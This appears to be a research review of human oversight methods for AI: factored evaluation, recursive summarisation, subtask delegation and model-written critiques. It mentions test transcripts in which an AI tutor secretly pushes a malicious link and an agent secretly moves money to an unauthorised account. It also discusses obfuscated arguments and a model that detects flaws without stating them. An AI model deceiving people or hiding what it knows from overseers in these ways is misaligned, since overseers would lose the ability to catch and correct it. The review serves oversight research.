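*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes one such experiment, which Ought ran in autumn 2018. It took up about half of the roughly 100 hours of participants' time that Ought (2018) reported at the end of that year. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require a short computer program. One of the simpler problems is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The researchers estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem.

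In the relay, each player had ten minutes. The first received only the problem. Each later player took over a shared document of notes and the code written so far, having seen none of it before their turn. The website could check the final answer, so the researchers knew for certain when a group had succeeded.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range for one person working alone. But many relays stopped early (only 25 had more than five players), so the failures don't show that the method couldn't solve those problems. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone.

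The players' difficulties are more informative than the score. One participant remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read the problem and the earlier attempts. The same participant made good progress when somebody had left a job that required no understanding of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest relay took 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, and it failed at least partly because of an error in one line of code. To find the error, someone had to understand both the problem and the program, and nobody had time to do both.

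These players had little time, but they weren't isolated, because they could look at anything they liked. Full isolation would have made the bug even harder to find, because a line of code can look fine to someone who doesn't know what the program is for.

### From doing the task to judging the answer

In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants do a task in parts to having them judge a finished answer in parts. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. If experts or AI systems can already write good answers, a crowd doesn't need to reproduce them. Training a model also requires judgments of what is better or worse, which examples of good work don't provide by themselves. Finally, the early experiments had shown that interesting tasks split into too many parts to manage.

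In the new experiments, the question was what a music reviewer thought of an album. Two experts who had read the review proposed different answers, one honestly and the other to mislead. The evaluator could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, and ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a different evaluator with the same reading limit decided which answer was honest. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

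This arrangement keeps the questions of a free conversation but spreads them over many people. Ought could not show that it worked reliably. Ought had expected participants to discover good ways of asking questions as they played, but most of what they found suited only this game. The number of cases was again a problem. One question about a review grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and it still had no verdict after more than two months. Ought then had the two experts agree on one line of questioning to pursue and concede everything else.

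### Claim trees about film reviews

The experiment Ought published in January 2020 left out the questioning. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The claim could be true or false, but she had to be at least 90% sure which. Either way, she then built a small argument for it, which Ought calls a claim tree. The main claim rested on subclaims, and each subclaim on short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

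Some evaluators saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and the opposing quotations, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. None of the evaluators saw the review. At least four people judged each step, with an average of 7.5 people per step.

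Ought combined the estimates with a weakest-link rule, which counts a claim as true only if every step in its tree is good enough. A step is good enough if a chosen percentile of its estimates exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, if four people put a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. Using this figure gives the sceptics more influence than using the average, which is 25%.

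The researchers analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. They also tested two simpler versions of each tree, one with the claim alone and one in which quotations supported the claim directly. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
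|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Judgments per tree | 17 | 7 | 32 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The full trees look useful here. The method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so an accepted claim was very probably true. But the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall at a precision above 80%. For the full trees, these were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. The 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate, so one sceptical judgment among about 32 was enough to reject a claim.

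Less extreme settings did much worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision was 60%, recall 50% and accuracy 59%. Calling every claim false would have given 51% accuracy. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 55%. A method that has to work on new claims can't choose its settings after seeing the results, so 69% is best read as an upper limit for these trees.

The subclaims may not have helped. Accuracy was only slightly higher than with quotations alone, and Ought found no clear difference between the two versions. The trees also needed more than four times as many judgments, and evaluators of the main claim could read more text than those in the quotations-only version.

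There is some better evidence that evaluators could recognise bad steps. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of the estimates it received, nine of the false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the true claims. A very weak step was therefore a good sign that a claim was false, but most of the false claims had no such step. Evaluators disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average estimate above 50% even when the claim was false.

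### Claims that passed and claims that failed

Ought reviewed the errors at the 25th-percentile setting and lists nine false claims that evaluators accepted, although its precision and accuracy figures imply eight. In eight of the nine, evaluators didn't notice that evidence for part of the claim was missing. Eight cases also involved steps that were too complicated, and three involved ambiguous or figurative quotations.

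One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, but to someone who reads only the quotations, they sound like teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised they were adults, partly because one of the characters is a college graduate, but the clues were too scattered for the opposing expert to fit into a 200-character quotation. Ought describes such cases as ones where the claim seems more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review.

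In another case, evaluators could see the evidence, but it didn't fully support the conclusion. The claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. They didn't show that he welcomed the spread of its politics, and in fact he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Evaluators missed this gap, and the opposing expert couldn't explain it to them because the expert could respond only with quotations from the review.

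The opponent might have prevented this second error with a sentence of explanation, which Ought proposed allowing. The example of the activists is harder for an isolated evaluator, because she can't read the text and would have to trust the opponent's explanation of it.

The method also rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of these rejections. In six, the evidence was indirect. For example, one review had a paragraph about the main character's daily humiliations, including a stranger who spoils the plot of the novel she is reading. The paragraph as a whole suggests that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence does, so there was no convincing quote to include in the tree.

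Evaluators could see far more text in each step than low-bandwidth oversight would allow. Even the smaller steps could contain 400 characters of quotations, or about 65 words, and Christiano considers even 38 words unsafe. So the evaluators lacked important context even though, by his estimates, the steps were large enough to leave them open to manipulation.

The experiment was small and not very representative. Ought's own staff wrote the claims, chose ones that suited small trees, and knew what the experiment was for. Some evaluators judged several steps of the same tree, though the researchers excluded the judgments of people who reported that this had influenced them. Ought hoped that deeper trees would do better, and planned to extend the method to whole collections of books. Wei Dai later commented under Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*,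 that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked why no further ones had appeared. The next entries in Ought's list of its work on factored cognition are tools from 2022 for writing programs in which language models do the separate steps.

### How errors build up

Under the weakest-link rule, even good evaluators can reject many true claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument has four steps and that evaluators accept each sound step 90% of the time. A true claim with four sound steps then passes with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. If a false claim has three sound steps and one flawed step that evaluators accept 30% of the time, it passes with probability 0.9³ × 0.3, or 22%. The table extends the example to arguments of other lengths.

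| Steps in the argument | True claims that pass | False claims that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | 66% | 22% |
| 10 | 35% | 12% |
| 20 | 12% | 4% |

True claims are three times as likely to pass as false ones, however long the argument is. If half of all claims are true, 75% of the accepted ones will be true. But the method rejects more true claims as arguments get longer. To accept 90% of true claims with 20 steps, evaluators would have to accept each sound step 99.5% of the time.

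Voting can help if the evaluators' mistakes are independent. With seven evaluators per step and a majority vote, a sound step passes 99.7% of the time and the flawed one about 13%. Four-step arguments then pass 99% of the time for true claims and 12.5% for false ones. This is much more accurate than using one evaluator per step, but it takes seven times as many judgments.

But if a step misleads most evaluators in the same way, voting makes the error more likely. Suppose 70% of people would accept the claim about high-school activists after reading the two quotations, because they lack the same context. A majority of seven evaluators would then accept it 87% of the time. Voting also doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, which is long and written so that nobody can find the false step.

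Errors also compound when language models work in steps. Researchers at EleutherAI, an open research group, reported GPT-3's accuracy on nested calculations in a blog post. Working one step at a time, GPT-3 was right on 66% of problems with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it had to give the answer in one go, it was right on 15%, 4% and under 2%. Splitting the calculation helped a great deal, but accuracy still fell quickly with each level of nesting. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models make far fewer mistakes per step, so they can work through longer chains before errors accumulate in the same way.

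### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used decomposition to train GPT-3 to summarise novels. The novels averaged more than 100,000 words, and the team wanted to avoid paying people to read them. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again, and this was repeated until there was a single summary of the book.

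Raters compared the model's summaries at every level of this process, and the researchers trained the model to produce summaries like those the raters preferred. Raters at the lowest level read a passage of the book. Those at higher levels read the model's summaries from the level below instead of the book, and were told to judge the new summary against those. Raters also saw summaries of earlier parts, which gave them some idea of the story so far. This made them less isolated than Ought's evaluators, but the person who approved the final summary might not have read any of the novel.

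This saved a lot of time. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took at least another hour. A rater needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage and one and a half to compare two summaries of it. The researchers estimated that each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much if people had read the books.

To test the quality of the model's summaries, Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Each reader wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. On average, the model's summaries were still clearly worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

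The same model scored much higher on the separate parts than on whole books. Raters who saw one part at a time took the lower-level summaries as given, so they could approve each new summary without noticing how much had already gone wrong. Errors also made the raters less reliable. They agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were confusing. Further training on the upper levels didn't help. A version trained only on each book's first dozen or so passages and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on all levels.

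Some of the errors occurred because the model summarised each passage in isolation. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model summarised the passage as a request for "her hand in marriage". A rater who saw only that passage would have had little reason to object. Summaries can also lose information even when no single one contains a mistake. If an author builds up a love affair or a grudge through dozens of small details, each one is too minor for the summary of its passage, and the final summary leaves out a main theme of the book.

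The result is out of date as a finding about models. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, so the researchers had to cut up the books for the model as well as for the raters. Current models can process an entire novel at once and would correctly report that the man was asking for a dance. But human raters don't read any faster than they did then, so a company that wants human judgments on book summaries still has to pay for 12 hours of reading or find something shorter that people can judge.

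Wu and colleagues would have preferred a less strict form of isolation. A rater would judge the summary against the book itself, using the lower-level summaries as a guide and going back to the original text wherever those summaries seemed confusing or contradictory. The researchers thought this approach would be especially attractive if the model could also answer the rater's questions about the book, but they ruled the approach out at the time because GPT-3 could only take short inputs and raters would have had more work.

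## Raters given checking questions or parts of a task

Four recent studies come close to the less strict form of isolation that Wu and colleagues would have preferred. In each, a model split the task into parts, but the raters also saw the whole question and in most cases could look things up, so the subquestions were separate but not isolated. The studies test whether having the parts helps someone judge the whole, but they can't show whether isolation protects a rater from a persuasive argument.

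| Study | What raters got with each part | Who gave the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | A question to research | The rater |
| Xu and colleagues | The model's answer, or a request for help with it | The model |
| Shi and colleagues | The same, over several rounds | The model, after which the rater reviewed it |
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | Quotations from web pages, sometimes with the model's reasoning and verdict | The rater |

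### A list of questions to check

Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban. The researchers had the questions written or reworded so that nobody could find an answer by searching for the exact wording.

For each question, participants first used a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing only that such answers were right most of the time (the actual figure was 75%), and adjusted the slider. After about 20 minutes of online research, which they recorded on video, they adjusted it a final time. The researchers did not allow them to use ChatGPT or similar tools.

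About half of the participants, chosen at random, also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its own answer. This was the list for the Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, where GPT-4 had preferred the translation with *klaku* to the one with *krixa*:

| Question to research | Priority | GPT-4's reason, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does *klaku* mean? | High | Settles whether A translates "cry" correctly |
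| What exactly does *krixa* mean? | High | Settles whether B wrongly turns crying into screaming |
| Do the opening words mean "At the funeral, I"? | Medium | The answer seems confident here, but this is worth verifying |
| Does the construction around the verb mean "can only"? | Medium | Confirms that the speaker could do nothing else |
| Is there a better translation than A or B? | Low | The answer seems to have overlooked this |
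| Do nuances or idioms affect the translation? | Low | The emotional context might matter |

Both translations have the same opening words and the same construction for "can only", so looking these up can't help anyone choose between them. Finding a third, better translation wouldn't help much either. Only the two dictionary questions, and perhaps the one about idiom, could help much with the choice.

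Participants with a list were right on 73% of the questions, and those without one on 74%. Given the spread of the scores, the lists probably didn't raise accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

The study ran in two waves. In the first, with 67 people, the group with lists did significantly worse (72% against 74%). In the second, with 39 people, that group scored 75% against 74%, not a significant difference. Before the second wave, the researchers introduced a $15 bonus for each right answer and dropped a rule that people who reached a conclusion early should spend the rest of their 20 minutes checking GPT-4's claims. Either change could have removed the disadvantage, but the second wave was also small enough that a remaining disadvantage could have gone undetected.

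### Why the lists did not help

Participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Those with a list gained just as much confidence in wrong answers as those without one, and less confidence in right answers.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias made participants more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. This could easily happen with the Lojban list. Someone who confirms that the opening words mean "At the funeral, I" may trust GPT-4's choice of *klaku* more, even though the same words appear in the translation it rejected.

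Many of the questions were also poor. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to guide a non-expert's research productively, and only half of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, the list contained at least one question the experts considered useful. But participants had to find it among about six questions, and the priority labels were little help.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored only 50% and 58%. This group was very small and not randomly assigned, but its scores are what one would expect if seeing GPT-4's answer moves both careful and careless researchers towards GPT-4's level of accuracy.

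The freelancers were expensive. They earned $17.50 per question, or $840 for all 48, and the bonus raised the average in the second wave to about $28 per question. In the main study, base pay alone was about $89,000 for 5,088 judgments, which were slightly less accurate than GPT-4's own answers.

The team also tried the same kind of checking without people. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet split questions and answers into facts that a web search could verify, and a search program labelled each fact as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. Claude then used the labels to reach a verdict. This was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly.

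### Sending the uncertain parts to people

The freelancers had to research everything themselves. Subtask delegation is meant to save this effort by having a model do the parts it is confident about and people do the rest.

In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered all of them and gave each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. The rater saw the question and the subtasks together. Answers with a confidence below 0.8 appeared in orange, and she had to enter something for each before submitting. The others had a green badge, and she could leave them alone or override them. GPT-5-mini then wrote the final answer from her entries and its own answers, so the rater never gave a verdict on the question as a whole.

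The researchers are inconsistent about what raters saw. In their analysis of over-reliance, they write that raters answered the subtasks "without viewing model answers". But the appendix describes an interface, with a screenshot, that displays the model's answer to each subtask. So raters saw the model's answers to the subtasks, but not its answer to the whole question.

On average, the model split a question into 8.86 subtasks and sent 20% of them to people. Raters earned £15 an hour. People working without help took about three minutes per question, so each of their answers cost roughly 75p.

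The researchers tested delegation only on questions where GPT-5-mini had reported low confidence. The table gives the number of correct answers on the 122 test questions, based on the majority answer of about three raters. The column for two suggestions covers a simpler kind of help, in which raters saw the model's two most likely answers.

| Questions | Total | People alone | Two suggestions | Subtasks | Model alone | Subtasks sent to people |
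|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (web research) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 48.6% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 21.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 32.6% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 4.0% |
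| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2.3% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 12.5% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 | 20.0% |

The subsets are so small that percentages exaggerate the differences. Xu and colleagues report a gain of 25 percentage points on QuALITY, which is four questions out of 16, and a loss of 41.7 points on GPQA, which is five out of 12.

The QuALITY result also has little to do with helping people, because the model sent them almost none of the subtasks. The final answers were exactly as accurate as the model's alone. FACTS Search is a better example of delegation working as intended. Its questions chain several facts together, for instance by asking which politician took office in the same year as some other event. People could look up each fact separately, and the combined answers were right more often than those of people alone or the model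 alone. But the lead over people alone was only 11 questions to nine.

Delegation led to a correct answer on only one of the 12 GPQA questions, a chemistry problem that can be solved one reagent at a time. The other 11 required considering several technical constraints together. On some of them, GPT-5-mini gave every subtask a confidence of at least 0.9 and sent none to people, but the final answer was wrong.

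Another weakness of the GPQA comparison is that the first option was always correct. People working alone chose the first option more often on GPQA than on other multiple-choice sets. They may have picked it out of habit or known some of the answers, and the published figures don't show which. If it was habit, their score is too high and the comparison overstates the loss from delegation.

### Losing the original question

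Delegation produced wrong answers to all 17 questions about deception. Each question was whether the AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. People alone got nine of the 17 right, about as many as expected by chance. In their main text, Xu and colleagues describe the delegation result as a change of zero points, but the appendix shows that accuracy was zero.

The researchers found the cause when they read the subtasks. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tries to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten subtasks about gardening, including weed removal, groundcover plants and ways to keep cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. This became 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The model answered all 14 with high confidence and sent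 none to people.

Neither list included a subtask about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A rater who read the transcript may well have noticed the link, but nobody asked her about it, and the model wrote the final answer. The subtasks for Web of Lies came closer, since they checked the false claim the assistant was promoting, and the two given to people concerned its sources and possible other motives. But none directly addressed whether it was being deceptive.

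The model failed in a similar way on logic puzzles from BIG-Bench. It translated each character's statement into formal logic and gave the translations a confidence of 1.00, but it included no subtask for working out which statements could be true together, which is the only hard part of the puzzle.

Delegation also depends on the model having low confidence where it is wrong. On the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Even with good subtasks, the model might therefore have answered the important ones itself instead of delegating them.

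Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model what kind of task it is splitting. For deception, the model could then write a question about whether the assistant's behaviour in each passage fits its stated goal. They also consider not splitting such tasks and instead showing raters the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

Shi and colleagues later had the model state the overall objective first and explain how each subtask was relevant to it, and the total failure did not recur. On 106 SHADE-Arena transcripts, raters given subtasks were right 72% of the time, compared with about 61% for unaided raters. But the model alone also scored 72%, so the raters did not improve on its accuracy.

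### Two suggestions instead of subtasks

In the simpler form of help, GPT-5-mini offered its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and the rater then gave her own. Individual raters were right 38.3% of the time with two suggestions, 28.4% without help and 26.3% with subtasks. These differences change considerably when the questions are split by whether the model alone was right.

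| Individual accuracy | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Raters did significantly better with help than alone only when they had two suggestions and the model was right. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence of over-reliance, and point out that raters adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time even when it was wrong. But the correction rate was slightly higher with two suggestions than without help, so raters benefited less where the model was wrong, with no sign that the suggestions harmed them.

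The researchers also think that subtasks carry less risk of over-reliance, because accuracy with subtasks stayed near the unaided level whether the model was right or wrong. This is probably because subtasks failed on the deception questions. The model alone had been right on 14 of those 17 questions, so they lower the subtask accuracy where the model was right. Recalculating from the published scores without the deception questions gives an accuracy with subtasks of about 52% where the model was right, compared with between 35% and 45% for people alone. Where the model was wrong, it was about 21%, compared with 16% to 20%. So subtasks, like suggestions, seem to have helped mainly where the model already had the right answer.

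### Answers already filled in

Shi and colleagues tested a more elaborate version, iterative subtask delegation, on 3,957 questions. They had a total of 416 raters, with three answering each question with each kind of help. Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks and answered each one several times. Its confidence on a subtask was the share of attempts that gave the most common answer.

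High-confidence answers appeared already filled in, and the rater could edit them. She completed the remaining subtasks and reported how confident she was. Gemini then either split the unresolved subtasks further or combined everything into a final answer for her to review.

Subtasks raised overall accuracy by only two points because a gain on the questions Gemini got right was mostly offset by a loss on those it got wrong. On its own, Gemini answered about 63% of the questions correctly. On these, the raters' most common answer was right 78% of the time without help and 89% of the time with subtasks, a gain of about 290 right answers. On the rest, the correction rate fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, a loss of about 210.

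The pre-filled answers are a likely reason. On CulturalBench, a set of 1,227 questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. The raters were supposed to supply what the model lacked, but they mostly reviewed answers it had already filled in.

In one example, raters had to say which of two replies a user had preferred. The user was worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. All three unaided raters correctly chose the reply that engaged with this point. With subtasks, all three chose the other reply, which opened with generic reassurance. Gemini had already filled in that this reply was more empathetic, and also that it was better overall. The raters took between one and six minutes over this, compared with 80 seconds at most without help, so the extra time did not make them more independent. (They could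 not see the earlier conversation, so the user's preference may not be a fair test of which reply was better.)

Subtasks can also hide the model's correct answer from raters. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after an unnamed Danish musician and 60 years after an unnamed Danish producer. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three started from a different pre-filled fact about a Danish film-maker's year of birth, and each ended with a different wrong director.

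Suggested answers had a similar effect on corrections. Anthropic's Sonnet offered three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. Overall accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%, and the correction rate against Sonnet's own answers fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, raters picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% on the set about users' preferences. They did not know which candidate was Sonnet's top choice, so its reasons for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive than its reasons for the right one.

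Xu and colleagues saw no such fall in corrections, perhaps because they tested suggestions only on questions where the model had low confidence. On those questions, unaided raters corrected fewer than a fifth of the model's errors, so the correction rate had much less room to fall.

The lost corrections matter for safety. One set of questions was about whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. On detailed plans that were unsafe, raters were right 89.7% of the time without help, 84.9% with subtasks and 81.2% with suggestions. They became more accurate on safe plans, but approving an unsafe plan is usually worse than rejecting a safe one.

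### Comparing groups without random assignment

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational because their records don't show that they assigned raters to the different kinds of help at random. They collected the answers in separate studies on a recruitment website in July and August 2026. The groups could therefore have differed in ability, and some were small. For the robot questions, 11 people worked without help, 21 with suggestions and 43 with subtasks.

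The two kinds of help also came from different models, Sonnet and Gemini, so any difference in results could be due to the models. The researchers calculated the correction rates against answers that each model had given separately, which were not always the answers raters saw. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web when giving those separate answers but not when helping raters.

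A shift towards Gemini's answers would explain both the lower correction rate in the group with subtasks and the 11.5-point rise in accuracy on questions that Gemini got right. Raters were not randomly assigned, so weaker raters in that group could also explain the lower correction rate. But weaker raters would presumably have done worse on the questions that Gemini got right too, so the shift is the more plausible explanation.

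The two-point rise in overall accuracy is much less certain, as shown by two errors that the researchers caught and corrected. On FACTS Search, they had at first included older answers from unaided raters, which gave the unaided group about seven votes per question instead of three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the help appeared to lower accuracy. On CulturalBench, their program had discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks. This produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset.

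### Quotations instead of answers

Recchia and colleagues gave raters questions without answers. In both studies of delegation, raters got answers, but mostly without sources they could check. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity*, the assistant supplied the sources. It split a sentence written by Gemini into separate factual claims, searched the web for each claim and selected verbatim quotations. It then explained what the quotations implied and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

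The researchers could show or hide each of these layers. They divided raters into ten groups of about 70, one of which worked without help, and compared the groups on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and unaided raters were right on 69.3%.

Search results together with the selected quotations raised accuracy to 73.3%. No other kind of help improved it significantly. Search results alone made no difference, so selecting the quotations seems to have been what helped. When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, they were right 86% of the time where its overall verdict was right, compared with 79% when they saw quotations without a verdict. But where the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, which cancelled the gain.

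A rater can judge for herself whether a quotation supports the claim, without trusting the assistant's conclusion. Participants in the 2022 chat experiment did something similar when they searched a story for the passage the model had mentioned. A less encouraging explanation for why quotations did no harm is that the assistant may have found good evidence even when its verdict was wrong. The experiment did not test bad quotations.

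The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, were now significantly less accurate than those working alone.

Practice may also have contributed to the study's best result. The researchers used the assistant's verdict where its confidence was high and the raters' majority vote on the other sentences. The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% for the combination with unaided raters and 91.3% for the combination with raters who saw quotations. But the raters with quotations took part later, when many people in the pool had more practice. In the final round, the combination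 with unaided raters reached 90.3%, so practice may account for about half of the two-point difference.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), another study of fact-checking, suggests that an assistant's reasoning can be harmless if it stays close to the sources. The explanations in this study picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they had contributed to the AI system's verdict or its uncertainty. People who read them did not rely on wrong advice any more than people who got no explanation. The researchers suspect that this kind of explanation makes inconsistencies and weak arguments easier to notice. They also warn that evidence chosen selectively or taken out of context could be very persuasive. Accurate quotations misled Ought's evaluators into believing that a film was about high-school activists.

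## Written critiques as help without conversation

An evaluator who gets only a quotation still has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with an answer. A critique points out a flaw for her, but the model chooses which flaw, and she can't reply. Recchia and colleagues showed people two-sided arguments before a chat, and Shi and colleagues tested candidate answers. Critiques differ from both because a critic can give a reason to doubt an answer without offering the right one.

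### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. People wrote summaries for a model to imitate, then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a new model to imitate both the human-written summaries and the critiques. Because one model did both jobs, any information the summariser had about its mistakes should also be available to the critic.

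One story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and its last words are "Minecraft Steve". The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned the video game, which a rater can confirm by reading the story's last line.

In the main experiment, raters looked for flaws in summaries of texts that were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others, including some with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Half the raters also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click.

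| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws found per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Across all the summaries, raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. Many of the extra flaws were minor omissions, but raters also found more serious ones. The last three rows are the best evidence, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries knew the deliberate flaw and judged whether the other reported flaws were real. Even with critiques, raters missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. The task was also fairly easy, taking people at most about ten minutes, so the result may not carry over to answers that people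 can't judge unaided.

### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't state

The same model could estimate the probability that a summary was flawed, without saying why. Saunders and colleagues used this to test whether the model could describe every flaw it detected. They chose between two summaries of the same text in two ways. One was to keep the summary with the lower estimated probability of a flaw. The other was to have the model criticise both, ask a person how serious each criticised flaw was, and keep the summary with the less serious flaw.

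The model's unexplained estimate picked better summaries than critiques did. This advantage stayed about the same as the models got larger, so there was no sign that making them larger would be enough to remove it. On artificial tasks, the estimate also did better on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension questions.

The gap doesn't prove that the model detected a specific flaw and left it out of its critiques. It might, for example, have recognised the style of a careless writer without detecting any mistake. Either way, the critiques give the evaluator less information about the summary's quality than the model could have provided.

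Detecting an error and explaining it remain separate skills in later work. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages. In one published example, after the first stage, the critic recognised that an answer was wrong, but its advice was so poor that the revised answer was wrong too. After both stages, its advice led to a correct answer. The researchers also rated 93.3% of 600 sampled critiques as high-quality, but they sampled only critiques that had already led to a successful correction, so this figure doesn't show how often the critic fails.

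### Bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to a harder task, reviewing Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and checked that an existing critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques that would get high ratings.

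In one example, a program is supposed to open only files inside the folder "/safedir". It checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", but paths in a folder called "/safedir2" also start that way. CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a safer function.

The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had caught. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find. CriticGPT caught far more of them than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Even ChatGPT without special training caught more than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries. On natural bugs, other contractors preferred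 model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

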